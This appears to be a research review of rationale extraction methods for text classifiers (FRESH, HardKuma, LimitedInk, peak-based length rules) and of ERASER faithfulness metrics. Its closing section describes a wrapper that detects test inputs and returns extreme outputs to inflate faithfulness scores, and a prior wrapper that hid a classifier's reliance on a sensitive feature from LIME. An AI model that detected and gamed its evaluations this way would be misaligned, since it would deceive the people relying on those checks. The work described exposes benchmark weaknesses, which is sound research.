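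| Source of rationale | Movies: accuracy | Movies: readability | MultiRC: accuracy | MultiRC: readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 99% | 3.82 | 87% | 4.16 |
| Random, contiguous | 84% | 3.80 | 65% | 3.49 |
| Random, non-contiguous | 65% | 2.07 | 58% | 2.39 |
| Lei et al., contiguous | 88% | 4.17 | 57% | 3.63 |
| Lei et al., non-contiguous | 84% | 2.90 | 66% | 2.19 |
| FRESH, contiguous | 92% | 3.88 | 69% | 3.68 |
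| FRESH, non-contiguous | 87% | 3.63 | 65% | 2.50 |

People found contiguous rationales easier to read in every comparison. Using FRESH's rationales, they classified 92% of film reviews correctly when the words were contiguous and 87% when they were not, a difference of only five reviews that could easily be due to chance. The difference in readability was much larger on MultiRC, where people need complete statements of fact to check an answer, than on film reviews, which they can often classify from scattered words of praise or criticism.

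People classified 84% of film reviews correctly after reading a random contiguous 30% of the text, and 92% after reading FRESH's selection. On MultiRC, they got 65% right with a random span, 69% with FRESH's rationales and 87% with human rationales. FRESH's MultiRC rationales were therefore not very useful to people, although its own predictor did nearly as well with them as with the full text.

On MultiRC, people were slightly more confident with Lei et al.'s contiguous rationales than with FRESH's (2.90 vs. 2.78), but they were right less often (57% vs. 69%).

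### Tests on text from other domains

A selector that learns which words matter in restaurant reviews may choose badly in film reviews. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) tested this in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* by training models on one kind of text and applying them to another without retraining. They used two groups of three datasets, which gave 12 pairs of training and test data from different domains. One group contained SST, IMDB film reviews and Yelp reviews, and the other contained Amazon reviews of digital music, pantry products and musical instruments.

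They compared FRESH with a BERT model that read the full text, and they compared HardKuma with an LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, that also read the full text. The FRESH results below use top-k rationales and "scaled attention", which multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight. Each figure is the average F1 over five runs.

| Trained on | Tested on | Full-text BERT | FRESH | Full-text LSTM | HardKuma |
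|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | IMDB | 0.843 | 0.818 | 0.719 | 0.657 |
| SST | Yelp | 0.879 | 0.881 | 0.687 | 0.677 |
| IMDB | SST | 0.858 | 0.809 | 0.775 | 0.736 |
| IMDB | Yelp | 0.910 | 0.878 | 0.410 | 0.472 |
| Yelp | SST | 0.868 | 0.593 | 0.804 | 0.724 |
| Yelp | IMDB | 0.886 | 0.780 | 0.845 | 0.733 |

On the Amazon reviews, FRESH was between 0.007 and 0.055 behind full-text BERT, and HardKuma was never more than 0.016 behind its LSTM.

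HardKuma did not differ significantly from its full-text model in nine of the 12 pairs, while FRESH did not differ significantly from BERT in five. Chrysostomou and Aletras conclude that HardKuma can be used on other domains without a significant loss of accuracy. But some of those nine results are weak evidence. When HardKuma trained on SST and classified IMDB reviews, the standard deviation between runs was 0.151, so even a drop of 0.062 was not significant. When it trained on IMDB and classified Yelp reviews, it matched a full-text LSTM that had failed at the task, scoring an F1 of 0.41 on two equally common classes.

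FRESH usually had a higher F1 than HardKuma, though it had the advantage of using BERT. Chrysostomou and Aletras write that FRESH with scaled attention or DeepLIFT beat HardKuma in all cases, but their tables contain two exceptions with scaled attention and five with DeepLIFT. In one of the scaled attention exceptions, the training and test data were both digital music reviews, and HardKuma scored 0.668 to FRESH's 0.661. In the other, the models were trained on Yelp and tested on SST, and HardKuma scored 0.724 to FRESH's 0.593.

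Poor importance scores seem to explain much of FRESH's failure there. Chrysostomou and Aletras show how models trained on different datasets scored the words of the SST sentence "A painfully funny ode to bad behavior". The models trained on film reviews gave weight to "funny", while the model trained on Yelp concentrated on "behavior", which may matter more in restaurant complaints. If the selector leaves out "funny", a predictor that receives only three or four words can't make up for the loss.

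Li, He and colleagues (2023) repeated the test in *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification*, but trained the support model differently. They made it less sensitive to small changes in its input and trained its attention weights to resemble scores from a gradient method. With scaled attention, FRESH's F1 from Yelp to SST rose from 0.593 to 0.820, close to the 0.853 of their full-text model. From Yelp to IMDB, it rose from 0.780 to 0.867. But with plain attention, F1 from Yelp to SST fell from 0.698 to 0.581.

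The best selection rule also depends on the scores. With scaled attention, top-k gave a higher F1 than the contiguous rule in 16 of Chrysostomou and Aletras's 18 combinations of training and test data, including those within one domain. *Enjoy the Salience* (2021) also found that top-k rationales produced better FRESH classifiers. But with scores computed by multiplying each input vector by its gradient, the contiguous rule did better in 17 of the 18. On Yelp reviews, it raised F1 from 0.705 to 0.818. This may be because these scores are noisy for single words, and summing them over a span averages out some of the noise.

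Distracting text can also be a problem within the domain a model was trained on. In *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2022) found that jointly trained select-then-predict models withstood misleading added sentences better than full-text models on four of five tasks, but worse on hotel reviews.

### Tests on text from later periods

Zhao and colleagues, who got mixed results when they tested HardKuma and SPECTRA on newer text, also tested FRESH, keeping the top 20% of tokens by scaled attention. The table compares FRESH's F1 on text from the same period as its training data and on the newest text. X-FACT and FactCheck contain claims and stories that fact-checkers have rated.

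| Dataset | Full-text BERT: same period | Newest | FRESH: same period | Newest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 0.891 | 0.855 | 0.870 | 0.833 |
| X-FACT | 0.382 | 0.382 | 0.325 | 0.300 |
| FactCheck | 0.711 | 0.735 | 0.718 | 0.742 |
| Amazon digital music | 0.693 | 0.582 | 0.636 | 0.502 |
| Amazon pantry | 0.696 | 0.681 | 0.622 | 0.578 |
| Yelp | 0.603 | 0.610 | 0.565 | 0.585 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the passage of time affects FRESH with scaled attention no more than it affects a full-text model. This holds for AG News, FactCheck and Yelp, but not for the Amazon reviews. On pantry products, BERT's score fell by 0.015 and FRESH's by 0.044. On digital music, both scores fell a lot, FRESH's more than BERT's. The selector can adapt to some changes in vocabulary. In the fact-checking data, common words in the rationales changed from "web" and "site" in the older texts to "video"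 and "post" in the newest.

### Why faithfulness scores don't predict FRESH's accuracy

ERASER's metrics are not a reliable way to choose the best importance scores for FRESH before training a predictor. Chrysostomou and Aletras calculated 36 rank correlations between FRESH's F1 and either sufficiency or comprehensiveness, and only four were significant. Each correlation compared a handful of scoring methods, so only a very strong relationship could have reached significance. But some of the correlations were close to zero, and both metrics had a correlation of −0.67 with F1 when training on Yelp and testing on SST.

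On AG News, Zhao and colleagues found that DeepLIFT scores did worse than random scores on sufficiency, while scores that multiply inputs by gradients did better than random. Yet on text from the training period, FRESH had a higher F1 with DeepLIFT (0.867) than with the other method (0.815). When they then trained FRESH's predictor to reproduce the full-text model's predictions instead of the true labels, it matched that model on about 80% of newer Yelp reviews with DeepLIFT's rationales and 55% with the other method's.

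Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence against sufficiency as a measure of faithfulness. Another explanation is that the two tests measure different things. The sufficiency test gives fragments to a model that was trained on full texts and may handle fragments badly. FRESH trains a new model on fragments, and this model can learn to use words that the original model did not use or could interpret only in context. A rationale can therefore contain enough information to predict the label without being sufficient for the original model.

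*Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) compared the sufficiency of human rationales with their effect on classification and found that highly informative rationales were not likely to help a model classify the text correctly. Training models to put more attention on the rationales sometimes improved classification in other domains, but the results varied with the task and the type of model.

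## Choosing how long each rationale should be

FRESH can turn any importance scores into a hard selection, but someone has to choose the rationale length first. In *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models*, Chrysostomou and Aletras show why the length matters, using a model that classified "It's just incredibly dull" as negative. With a length of 20%, the rationale was only "incredibly", which could also appear in a positive review. When they allowed up to 40%, their method selected "incredibly dull".

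### Lengths fixed in advance

Most researchers set rationale length with one rule for a whole dataset. The model selects the average number of words that people marked, a fixed share of each text, or every token whose score exceeds a threshold.

The average length of human rationales depends on what the annotators were asked to do. In Movie Reviews, people marked about 9% of the words in the training texts but about 31% in the exhaustively annotated test texts. In a review of average length, that is 72 tokens versus 240. Researchers have used both figures as the human average. DeYoung and colleagues set their cut-off for importance scores near the lower one, and Jain and colleagues used the higher one.

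An average also doesn't show how rationale length varies between texts. *Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection* (2023) contrasts two film reviews from ERASER. The human rationale for one consists of very short phrases, while the rationale for the other covers a few sentences, so no single number of words would suit both.

The human average is still in use. Mihaila (2026), in *Learning to Explain*, trained a small network called ExpNet to predict human rationales from BERT's attention weights, and compared it with 13 established scoring methods. The comparison used SST, the hate-speech posts in HateXplain and ungrammatical sentences from a dataset called CoLA. ExpNet always trained on two of these datasets and was tested on the other. For the 13 established methods, Mihaila turned scores into hard selections as follows:

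1. Compute K, the average number of marked words per text in the training data. This gave 3 for SST, 9 for HateXplain and 15 for CoLA.
2. Rank the tokens of each test text by score and discard any with negative scores.
3. Keep the top K. If several tokens tie for the last place, prefer the one that comes earlier in the text.
4. If the text has fewer than K tokens, keep all of them.

On CoLA, this rule selected almost everything. Several methods had a recall of 1.000 and a precision of about 0.216, so they found every marked word, but nearly four-fifths of their selections were wrong. K was far too high. Methods could select up to 15 tokens per sentence, but the precision implies that people marked only about three words in an average test sentence (21.6% of 15). The cause of the mismatch is unclear, but the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet annotated the training sentences, while people annotated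 the test sentences.

The rule did not apply to ExpNet, which gives each token a probability of being important and keeps those above 0.5, or the single highest-scoring token if none reaches 0.5. ExpNet and the other methods differed greatly in how many words they selected for each word that people marked, a ratio found by dividing recall by precision.

| Dataset | Best established method: F1 | Words selected per marked word | ExpNet: F1 | Words selected per marked word |
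|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.350 | 0.8 | 0.398 | 2.3 |
| CoLA | 0.356 | 4.6 | 0.468 | 2.0 |
| HateXplain | 0.396 | 0.6 | 0.473 | 1.0 |

ExpNet's higher F1 therefore reflects both how it ranks words and how many it keeps. Mihaila also reports a measure of ranking alone, which needs no cut-off. On that measure, ExpNet was best on SST, but some gradient-based methods did slightly better on CoLA and HateXplain. On at least those two datasets, much of ExpNet's lead in F1 probably comes from keeping a more suitable number of words.

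Setting a rationale's length to a fixed share of the text requires no annotation, but it assumes that longer texts contain proportionally more evidence. A 20% share is three or four words of an average SST sentence and about 60 words of an average MultiRC passage. But a reviewer can state a verdict in five words whether the review has 50 words or 1,000. SPECTRA's results on IMDB reviews were the same with 2% of the words as with 20%, which suggests that a suitable share for one kind of text can be ten times too large for another.

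A score threshold lets the length vary, but the scores themselves depend on the length of the text. *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2023) makes this objection to a threshold of 0.1 that Camburu and co-authors used in 2019. In the example sentence from the description of FRESH, "The plot is thin but the acting is truly superb", a threshold of 0.1 keeps five tokens: "thin" (0.22), "but" (0.12), "acting" (0.13), "truly" (0.15) and "superb" (0.24). These scores are attention weights, which add up to one. A second sentence that received half of the attention would halve every score in the first. Only "thin" (0.11) and "superb" (0.12) would then pass, although the relative importance of the words in the first sentence had not changed. In a text of any length, at most nine tokens can have a weight above 0.1. ExpNet's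 threshold of 0.5 avoids this problem because its probabilities don't have to add up to one.

### Searching for the best rationale for each text

Chrysostomou and Aletras use the model's behaviour to set the rationale's length. For each text, their post hoc method builds many candidate rationales, masks each in turn and keeps the one whose masking changes the model's output most.

Each candidate rationale uses importance scores from one of six methods, including attention, LIME and several kinds of gradient. It can be any length from one token up to the fixed length that FRESH would use, and it can be either top-k or contiguous.

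Suppose a model is 90% confident that the example sentence is positive, and the rationale can be at most three tokens long. With the same attention scores, the search would compare five candidates. The confidence levels are invented.

| Words removed | Type | Confidence afterwards | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| superb | Either | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| thin, superb | Top-k | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| thin, truly, superb | Top-k | 0.58 | 0.32 |
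| truly superb | Contiguous | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| is truly superb | Contiguous | 0.44 | 0.46 |

The search would select "truly superb". The top-k rationale of three words has lower comprehensiveness because it includes "thin", which counts against a positive prediction, so removing it restores some of the model's confidence. A longer rationale can therefore score lower than a shorter one. All six scoring methods together could produce up to 30 different candidates for this sentence.

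To measure the change in output, Chrysostomou and Aletras mainly use the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If p and q are the model's class probabilities before and after the removal, and μ is their average, the divergence is

JSD = ½ Σ p log(p/μ) + ½ Σ q log(q/μ)

where the sums run over the classes. It is zero if the probabilities stay the same and grows as they move apart. In the example, it is 0.138 for "truly superb" and 0.129 for "is truly superb".

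Trying every length is slow for long texts. For MultiRC, finding the length of a top-k rationale took an average of 3.07 seconds per text. Testing lengths only in steps of 2% of the text reduced this to 0.51 seconds and lowered comprehensiveness by just 0.01. Steps of 5% were faster but gave worse rationales. Chrysostomou and Aletras also tried stopping as soon as an extra token made little difference. This worked poorly on long texts because the search often stopped before reaching all the important words. They also tried averaging the six sets of scores into one ranking, to avoid testing each set separately, but this didn't help.

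Their evaluation used Carton and colleagues' normalised metrics, and higher is better for both. The table compares the full search with the best fixed scoring method for each type of rationale.

| Dataset | Comprehensiveness: fixed top-k | Fixed contiguous | Search | Sufficiency: fixed top-k | Fixed contiguous | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
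| AG News | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Evidence Inference | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.43 | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| MultiRC | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.06 |

On MultiRC, the search raised comprehensiveness to 0.69, from 0.47 for the better of the two fixed results. But its sufficiency was below the better fixed result on all four datasets. The gap was largest on Evidence Inference, where contiguous rationales were far more sufficient than top-k ones. When Chrysostomou and Aletras restricted the search to contiguous rationales there, sufficiency rose from 0.49 to 0.76, but comprehensiveness fell from 0.88 to 0.67.

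Varying the rationale length improved comprehensiveness less than varying the scoring method. For contiguous rationales on MultiRC, varying only the length raised comprehensiveness from 0.47 to 0.54, while varying only the scoring method raised it to 0.60 and varying both raised it to 0.65. For top-k rationales on AG News, varying the scoring method raised it from 0.28 to 0.41, but also varying the length lowered it to 0.39.

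The rationales also became shorter. They averaged about 16% of the text on SST and AG News and 15% on MultiRC, where the maximum was 20%, and about 7% on Evidence Inference, where the maximum was 10%. Chrysostomou and Aletras conclude that practitioners no longer need to choose the length ad hoc.

Their own results cast doubt on this, because someone still has to set the maximum. Doubling it roughly doubled the average length of top-k rationales, from 15.0% to 29.3% on MultiRC, from 15.8% to 33.2% on AG News and from 7.5% to 14.7% on Evidence Inference. If the search were finding the amount of text that each prediction depended on, a higher maximum should have made little difference to most texts. Removing more text usually changes the output more, so the search tends to use much of the length allowed.

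A shorter rationale can be more informative. One article in Evidence Inference reported that bone grafts from the patient's own body had significantly better results than a synthetic material at three and six months, but found no difference at 12 months. Asked about 12 months, the model wrongly answered that there was a significant increase. The fixed-length rationale included the correct answer, so a reader could not tell why the model had got it wrong. The shorter one contained only the earlier improvement, which probably misled the model. Both rationales scored perfectly on sufficiency and comprehensiveness, so neither metric distinguished them.

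### A search that maximises its own score

The gain in comprehensiveness is less impressive than it looks, because the search selects rationales by almost the same quantity that the evaluation measures, which is how much the model's output changes when the rationale is removed.

Chrysostomou and Aletras also ran the search with other measures of change, including the fall in the predicted class's probability, which is exactly ERASER's comprehensiveness. Averaged over the datasets, the top-k rationales from that search had a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.63 or 0.64 (both figures appear in the paper) and a sufficiency of 0.38. The original search, which used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, gave 0.64 and 0.38, so in practice it was already maximising comprehensiveness.

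When the two quantities are identical, the search cannot lose to any fixed setting among its candidates. If C(i, s) is the comprehensiveness that setting s achieves on text i, then

average over i of [max over s of C(i, s)] ≥ max over s of [average over i of C(i, s)]

Suppose LIME scores 0.6 on one text and 0.2 on another, while attention scores 0.2 and 0.6. Each method averages 0.4, but choosing the better one for each text gives an average of 0.6. The same could happen if both methods gave words random importance scores, as long as they produced different rationales. Normalisation doesn't change this, because it divides the scores of all the candidates for a text by the same number.

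A fair control would therefore generate several random rankings for each text and keep the best. Chrysostomou and Aletras compare the search with a single random ranking, which doesn't show how much of the gain comes simply from having more candidates. They also remove scoring methods from the search one at a time, and interpret the resulting falls in comprehensiveness as evidence that the approach works. On Evidence Inference, removing attention scaled by its gradient lowered comprehensiveness from 0.84 to 0.70. But some fall was to be expected, because removing candidates can never raise the maximum, and the fall of 0.14 shows only that this method often supplied the best candidate.

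The two quantities don't match perfectly. On SST, letting the search vary the length of top-k rationales lowered comprehensiveness from 0.54 to 0.52, even though the fixed length was one of the options. One possible reason is that the Jensen–Shannon divergence ignores the direction of a change. If removing some words makes the model more confident, the divergence rises but comprehensiveness doesn't.

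Sufficiency is a more independent test because the search does not optimize for it. When Chrysostomou and Aletras varied only the scoring method, the selected rationales were significantly more sufficient than those of a single method in 18 of 24 comparisons. This suggests that the search usually avoids poor scoring methods, but it rarely beats the best one. For top-k rationales, it had higher sufficiency than the best single method only on AG News (0.44 against 0.37).

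*The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) takes this objection further by replacing the scoring methods with a beam search for an ordering of the words that maximises comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, both as defined in ERASER. The search outperformed the established methods on that target, often by a large margin. Even the simplest version, which keeps only one partial ordering at a time, clearly beat LIME and was more than ten times faster. The paper argues that anyone who accepts these metrics as the definition of a good explanation should use the search itself. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) also searches directly for rationales that do well on one of the metrics. Like ERASER's AOPC, it averages the results over several lengths, which doesn't determine how much text to show a reader.

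If the model behaves strangely on text with missing words, a direct search will find the words that cause the strangest behavior. A high score therefore doesn't show that the model used those words in the full text.

### Keeping the peaks

Kamp and colleagues choose the length from the pattern of scores, without running the model again. They borrow the idea of a peak from methods that detect events in time series. A token is in the rationale if its score is higher than both its neighbours' scores and the average score in the text.

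In the example sentence, the scores add up to 1.00 over 11 tokens, so the average is 0.091. "Plot", "thin", "acting" and "superb" all score higher than their neighbours, but "plot" scores only 0.08, which is below the average. The rule therefore keeps "thin", "acting" and "superb". It drops "but" and "truly", which passed the threshold of 0.1, because each is next to a word with a higher score.

When several neighbouring words score highly, the rule treats them as one signal and keeps only the highest-scoring word. The resulting rationale is spread over more of the sentence than a top-k rationale of the same length, which would contain "truly" instead of "acting". But the rule also breaks up phrases, so someone who reads only "thin", "acting" and "superb" could easily conclude that the acting was thin. Kamp and colleagues acknowledge that the rule favours isolated words, whereas people tend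 to group words into phrases.

Unlike a fixed threshold, the rule selects the same tokens if all the scores are halved, because the average is halved too. But text length can still affect the result. If the sentence were followed by 11 more tokens with scores of zero, the average would fall to 0.045 and the rationale would also include "plot".

To test the rule, Kamp and colleagues measured how often different scoring methods selected the same tokens. A token's relevance is the share of methods that selected it, and their measure, agreement@k, is the average relevance of all the tokens that at least one method selected. Suppose one method selects "thin", "truly" and "superb", and another selects "thin", "acting" and "superb". "Thin" and "superb" have a relevance of 1, and "truly" and "acting" have 0.5, so the agreement is 3/4 = 0.75.

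The agreement measure ignores tokens that no method selected, so easy agreement on unimportant tokens doesn't inflate it. For two methods, it equals ½ + ½ × (shared tokens / tokens selected by either), so it is 0.5 when they have no selected tokens in common. An agreement of 0.6 is therefore low, because on average the two methods shared only a fifth of the tokens that either selected.

The experiment used e-SNLI and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. It compared LIME, a method based on Shapley values called Partition SHAP, and four kinds of gradient score. With a fixed rationale length, LIME and Partition SHAP agreed most. The methods that agreed least with the others were integrated gradients, which add up gradients along a path from an empty input to the real one, and gradients multiplied by the input. Agreement generally rose with k, the number of words selected. It must eventually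 rise, because two methods that select the whole sentence agree completely.

The peak rule selected an average of 4.5 tokens with Partition SHAP and 7.3 with integrated gradients. People had highlighted about 4 on average, with a standard deviation of 3. Kamp and colleagues suggest that the rule could estimate how many words people would mark when there are no annotations. The estimate is close for Partition SHAP but nearly twice the human average for integrated gradients.

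Replacing a fixed length with the peak rule mainly helped the two gradient methods that had agreed least with the others. The table shows how much their agreement rose.

| Fixed length | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | +0.10 | +0.08 | +0.05 | +0.02 | +0.01 |
| Integrated gradients | +0.01 | +0.04 | +0.02 | +0.01 | 0.00 |

The gains were largest against very short rationales and disappeared for fixed lengths above 5, once the length was similar to the number of peaks. This suggests that the rule did better against rationales of one to five tokens because it selected more tokens. It selected about seven for each of these methods, and agreement tends to rise with the number of tokens.

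### Agreement on phrases

Two methods can also seem to disagree because they select different words from the same phrase. In *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024) compared methods on the same model and data, using two-word phrases of a determiner and a noun, such as "the ships". Plain gradients selected the noun in 1,951 of these phrases, and gradients multiplied by the input selected the determiner in 899 of those. A token-level comparison counts "the" and "ships" as a disagreement, although both point to the same part of the sentence.

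They therefore used a parser to divide each text into non-overlapping phrases, and counted a phrase as selected if a method had chosen at least one of its words. With the peak rule, average agreement between methods was 0.61 for tokens and 0.69 for phrases. Some of this increase would occur even with random selection, because a text has fewer phrases than tokens. Agreement was 0.54 for randomly chosen tokens and 0.57 for randomly chosen phrases, so the methods exceeded chance by 0.07 for tokens and 0.12 for phrases.

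That random baseline assumed rationales of four tokens, but the peak rule often selects more. In a stricter test, Kamp and colleagues shuffled each method's scores within each text, applied the peak rule to the shuffled scores and measured agreement with the original selection. Shuffling preserves the method's typical mix of high and low scores but removes any information about which words matter. If a method agrees with other methods no more than it agrees with its own shuffled scores, the apparent consensus could be due to chance.

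Integrated gradients failed the test because they agreed more with shuffled scores (0.60 for tokens, 0.69 for phrases) than with the other methods (0.58 to 0.59 for tokens, 0.66 to 0.68 for phrases). Gradients multiplied by the input did little better. Their agreement was below the shuffled baseline with some methods and barely above it with others. These two methods had benefited most from the peak rule in the earlier paper.

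Negative scores, which mark words that count against the predicted class, were part of the problem because they lower the average that a peak has to exceed. If five tokens have scores of −0.2, 0.3, −0.2, 0.1 and −0.2, the average is −0.04, so both 0.3 and 0.1 pass. Averaging only the positive scores gives 0.2, so only 0.3 passes.

With this change, integrated gradients selected an average of 3.5 tokens instead of 7.3, and all six methods averaged between 3.3 and 4.6. Every method then passed the shuffling test on both tokens and phrases. Kamp and colleagues recommend the new threshold but still consider the two gradient methods unreliable, because those methods agreed so little with the rest.

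The revised rule takes little compute and produces lengths close to human ones on e-SNLI, where people typically mark a few separate words. It is less likely to suit datasets such as BoolQ, where the average human rationale is an unbroken passage of 110 tokens, because two neighbouring tokens can't both be peaks. The experiments also measured only agreement between methods. Kamp and colleagues argue that methods that work in different ways are more likely to be faithful if they reach the same result, but they warn that some methods may agree because their designs are similar.

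### How much text readers need

Many select-then-predict models penalise every extra word, partly on the assumption that people understand short rationales best. *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2022) tested this assumption on film reviews.

LimitedInk is a select-then-predict model built to produce rationales of controlled length. Its selector uses the Gumbel trick to draw an important token k times and combines the draws into one mask. A penalty keeps the mask close to the target length. To compute it, the model sorts the mask values from lowest to highest and compares them with a list of zeros followed by k ones. For five tokens and k = 2, the sorted values 0, 0, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 differ from 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1 by a total of 0.4. Another penalty discourages gaps between selected tokens, as in Lei et al.'s model.

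Shen and colleagues trained a separate model for each rationale length from 10% to 50% of the text, in steps of 10%. On film reviews, the most accurate model used 50% of the text and had an F1 of 0.90, compared with 0.91 for a model that read the full text. The 50% model's rationales had a token F1 of 0.34 against the human rationales, higher than those of three other select-then-predict models in the same test.

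The reader experiment used 100 reviews that the models had classified correctly. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw only the selected words, with the gaps replaced by ellipses of random length to hide the review's length. They judged whether the full review was positive or negative and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

People do better when they see more text, so every rationale had a random counterpart with the same number of words in about the same number of separate pieces. This made ten versions of each review. Anyone who saw several versions of a review could have pieced together its text, so Shen and colleagues divided 200 workers into ten groups and gave each group only one version of each review. Of these, 110 workers took part and completed 1,169 sets of five reviews.

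Readers who saw 10% of the text chose the right label 61% of the time with LimitedInk's rationales and 63% of the time with random words, so the shortest rationales were no more helpful than random text. Shen and colleagues report a significant difference between the two conditions (p = 0.02), but they compared how often readers chose "positive" or "negative", not how often they were right. Their test doesn't show that the rationales were worse than random words.

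Longer rationales did help. The table gives the readers' F1 for each class.

| Length | Negative reviews: LimitedInk | Random | Positive reviews: LimitedInk | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| 30% | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| 40% | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| 50% | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.79 |

The advantage over random text grew from 0.03 at 20% to about 0.10 at 40%, then shrank. Shen and colleagues conclude that readers have most of the information they need at around 40%, whereas earlier work on these reviews usually selected 10% to 30%. F1 clearly levelled off only for negative reviews, and was still rising at 50% for positive ones.

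A short rationale can mislead a reader by leaving out the context of a word. In one of the paper's examples, a model that kept 20% of a sentence correctly predicted a positive label by relying on "life-affirming", but the word did not express the reviewer's own opinion. A predictor can still be right if the word usually appears in positive reviews, but a reader needs the surrounding words to know what the reviewer thought.

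The best length also depends on how well the selector chooses. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, people classified 92% of film reviews correctly from a continuous passage containing 30% of the text. That figure isn't directly comparable, because it counts the majority vote of three readers, but it suggests that such a passage can be enough. Since Shen and colleagues trained a separate model for each length, the poor result at 10% may also reflect a weak selector at that length. Another selector might have found a more useful 10%, such as the sentence giving the reviewer's verdict.

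## Raising ERASER scores without changing the explanations

A search can raise comprehensiveness by choosing different rationales for the same model. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) raised the scores much further by changing the model and keeping the rationales the same. This works because both of ERASER's faithfulness metrics depend on how the model handles fragments of text, but the model was trained only on complete texts.

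### Why fragments make a poor test

Removing the rationale "is truly superb" from "The plot is thin but the acting is truly superb" leaves "The plot is thin but the acting". A classifier trained on complete reviews hasn't learned how confident to be about such a fragment. If its confidence falls, the cause may be the loss of "superb" or just the broken sentence.

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured how large the second effect can be for images. A classifier was right on 76.68% of test images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels in each image with an average colour reduced its accuracy to 0.5%. But a new classifier trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels still held most of the information, so most of the fall came from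 the altered images being unlike those the first classifier was trained on.

The way words are removed also affects text classifiers. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal removed the same random words from test sentences in several ways. On film-review sentences, deleting the words, as ERASER does, lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by up to 4.7 percentage points more than blocking the model's attention to them. For BERT, setting the words' vectors to zero lowered accuracy by up to 10.5 points more than replacing the words with a mask token, a placeholder from BERT's original training. Because the removed words were the same, these differences must come from the removal method.

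Removing the words did change the output of this particular trained model, whatever a differently trained model would have done, so one could argue that the cause doesn't matter. Hase and colleagues accept that the output changed, but object that people expect an explanation to show what the model learned from its data. They imagine a BERT model trained to classify single words as positive or negative. To test an explanation, someone replaces the word with the mask token, which never appeared in the training data for this task. If the model gives the mask token a 0.9 probability of being positive, removing "superb" will seem to matter little. If training from another random starting point leads to a probability of 0.2, "superb" will seem decisive. The difference would be due to chance, not to anything the model had learned about "superb".

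### A wrapper that recognises the test

Hsia and colleagues put a wrapper around an ordinary BERT classifier. The wrapper contains a second BERT model, the detector, which classifies each input as an original text, a rationale on its own or a text with its rationale removed. In the last two cases, the detector also identifies the class that the classifier predicted from the full text. It therefore distinguishes 2n + 1 cases for a task with n classes, or five for a task with two.

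To train the detector, they used every training text along with its rationale and its remainder. The rationale was always the 10% of tokens with the highest importance scores. The wrapper then follows three rules:

1. If the input is an original text, return the classifier's output unchanged.
2. If it is a rationale for class y, return a probability of 1 for y.
3. If it is a remainder for class y, return 0 for y and 1 for another class chosen at random.

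As long as the detector recognises complete texts, users get the same predictions as before and the same rationales, which come from the original classifier. Hsia and colleagues point out that Slack and others had used a similar wrapper to hide a classifier's reliance on a sensitive feature from LIME. Unlike that attack, which changed the explanations, this one changes only their scores.

The highest possible scores follow from the definitions. Hsia and colleagues reverse the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better. Let c be the model's confidence in its predicted class on the full text, p its confidence in that class given only the rationale, and q its confidence given only the remainder. Since probabilities lie between 0 and 1,

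sufficiency = p − c ≤ 1 − c

comprehensiveness = c − q ≤ c

sufficiency + comprehensiveness = p − q ≤ 1

The sum cannot exceed 1 and doesn't depend on c. A model that is more confident on full texts has more room to improve on comprehensiveness and less on sufficiency. If a model is 70% confident that a review is positive, and 40% confident without the rationale, comprehensiveness is 0.3. The wrapper lowers the 40% to zero, which raises comprehensiveness to its limit of 0.7. With a perfect detector, both metrics would reach their limits on every text.

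The table shows the scores before and after adding the wrapper. The classifier's F1 stayed at 92.4 on Movies and 58.4 on BoolQ.

| Explanations | Movies: comprehensiveness | Movies: sufficiency | BoolQ: comprehensiveness | BoolQ: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 → 0.89 | −0.11 → −0.09 | 0.05 → 0.59 | −0.01 → 0.16 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 → 0.83 | −0.08 → −0.09 | 0.03 → 0.73 | 0.00 → 0.25 |
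| LIME | 0.38 → 0.82 | −0.01 → 0.00 | 0.09 → 0.73 | 0.08 → 0.26 |
| Random | 0.01 → 0.65 | −0.06 → 0.12 | 0.01 → 0.65 | −0.06 → 0.12 |

On Movies, random words scored 0.65 on comprehensiveness with the wrapper, above LIME's 0.38 without it. Sufficiency rose little on Movies because the original model's confidence already averaged 85.8% when it received only the rationale. Its confidence averaged 77.7% on the rest of the input, which left far more room to raise comprehensiveness.

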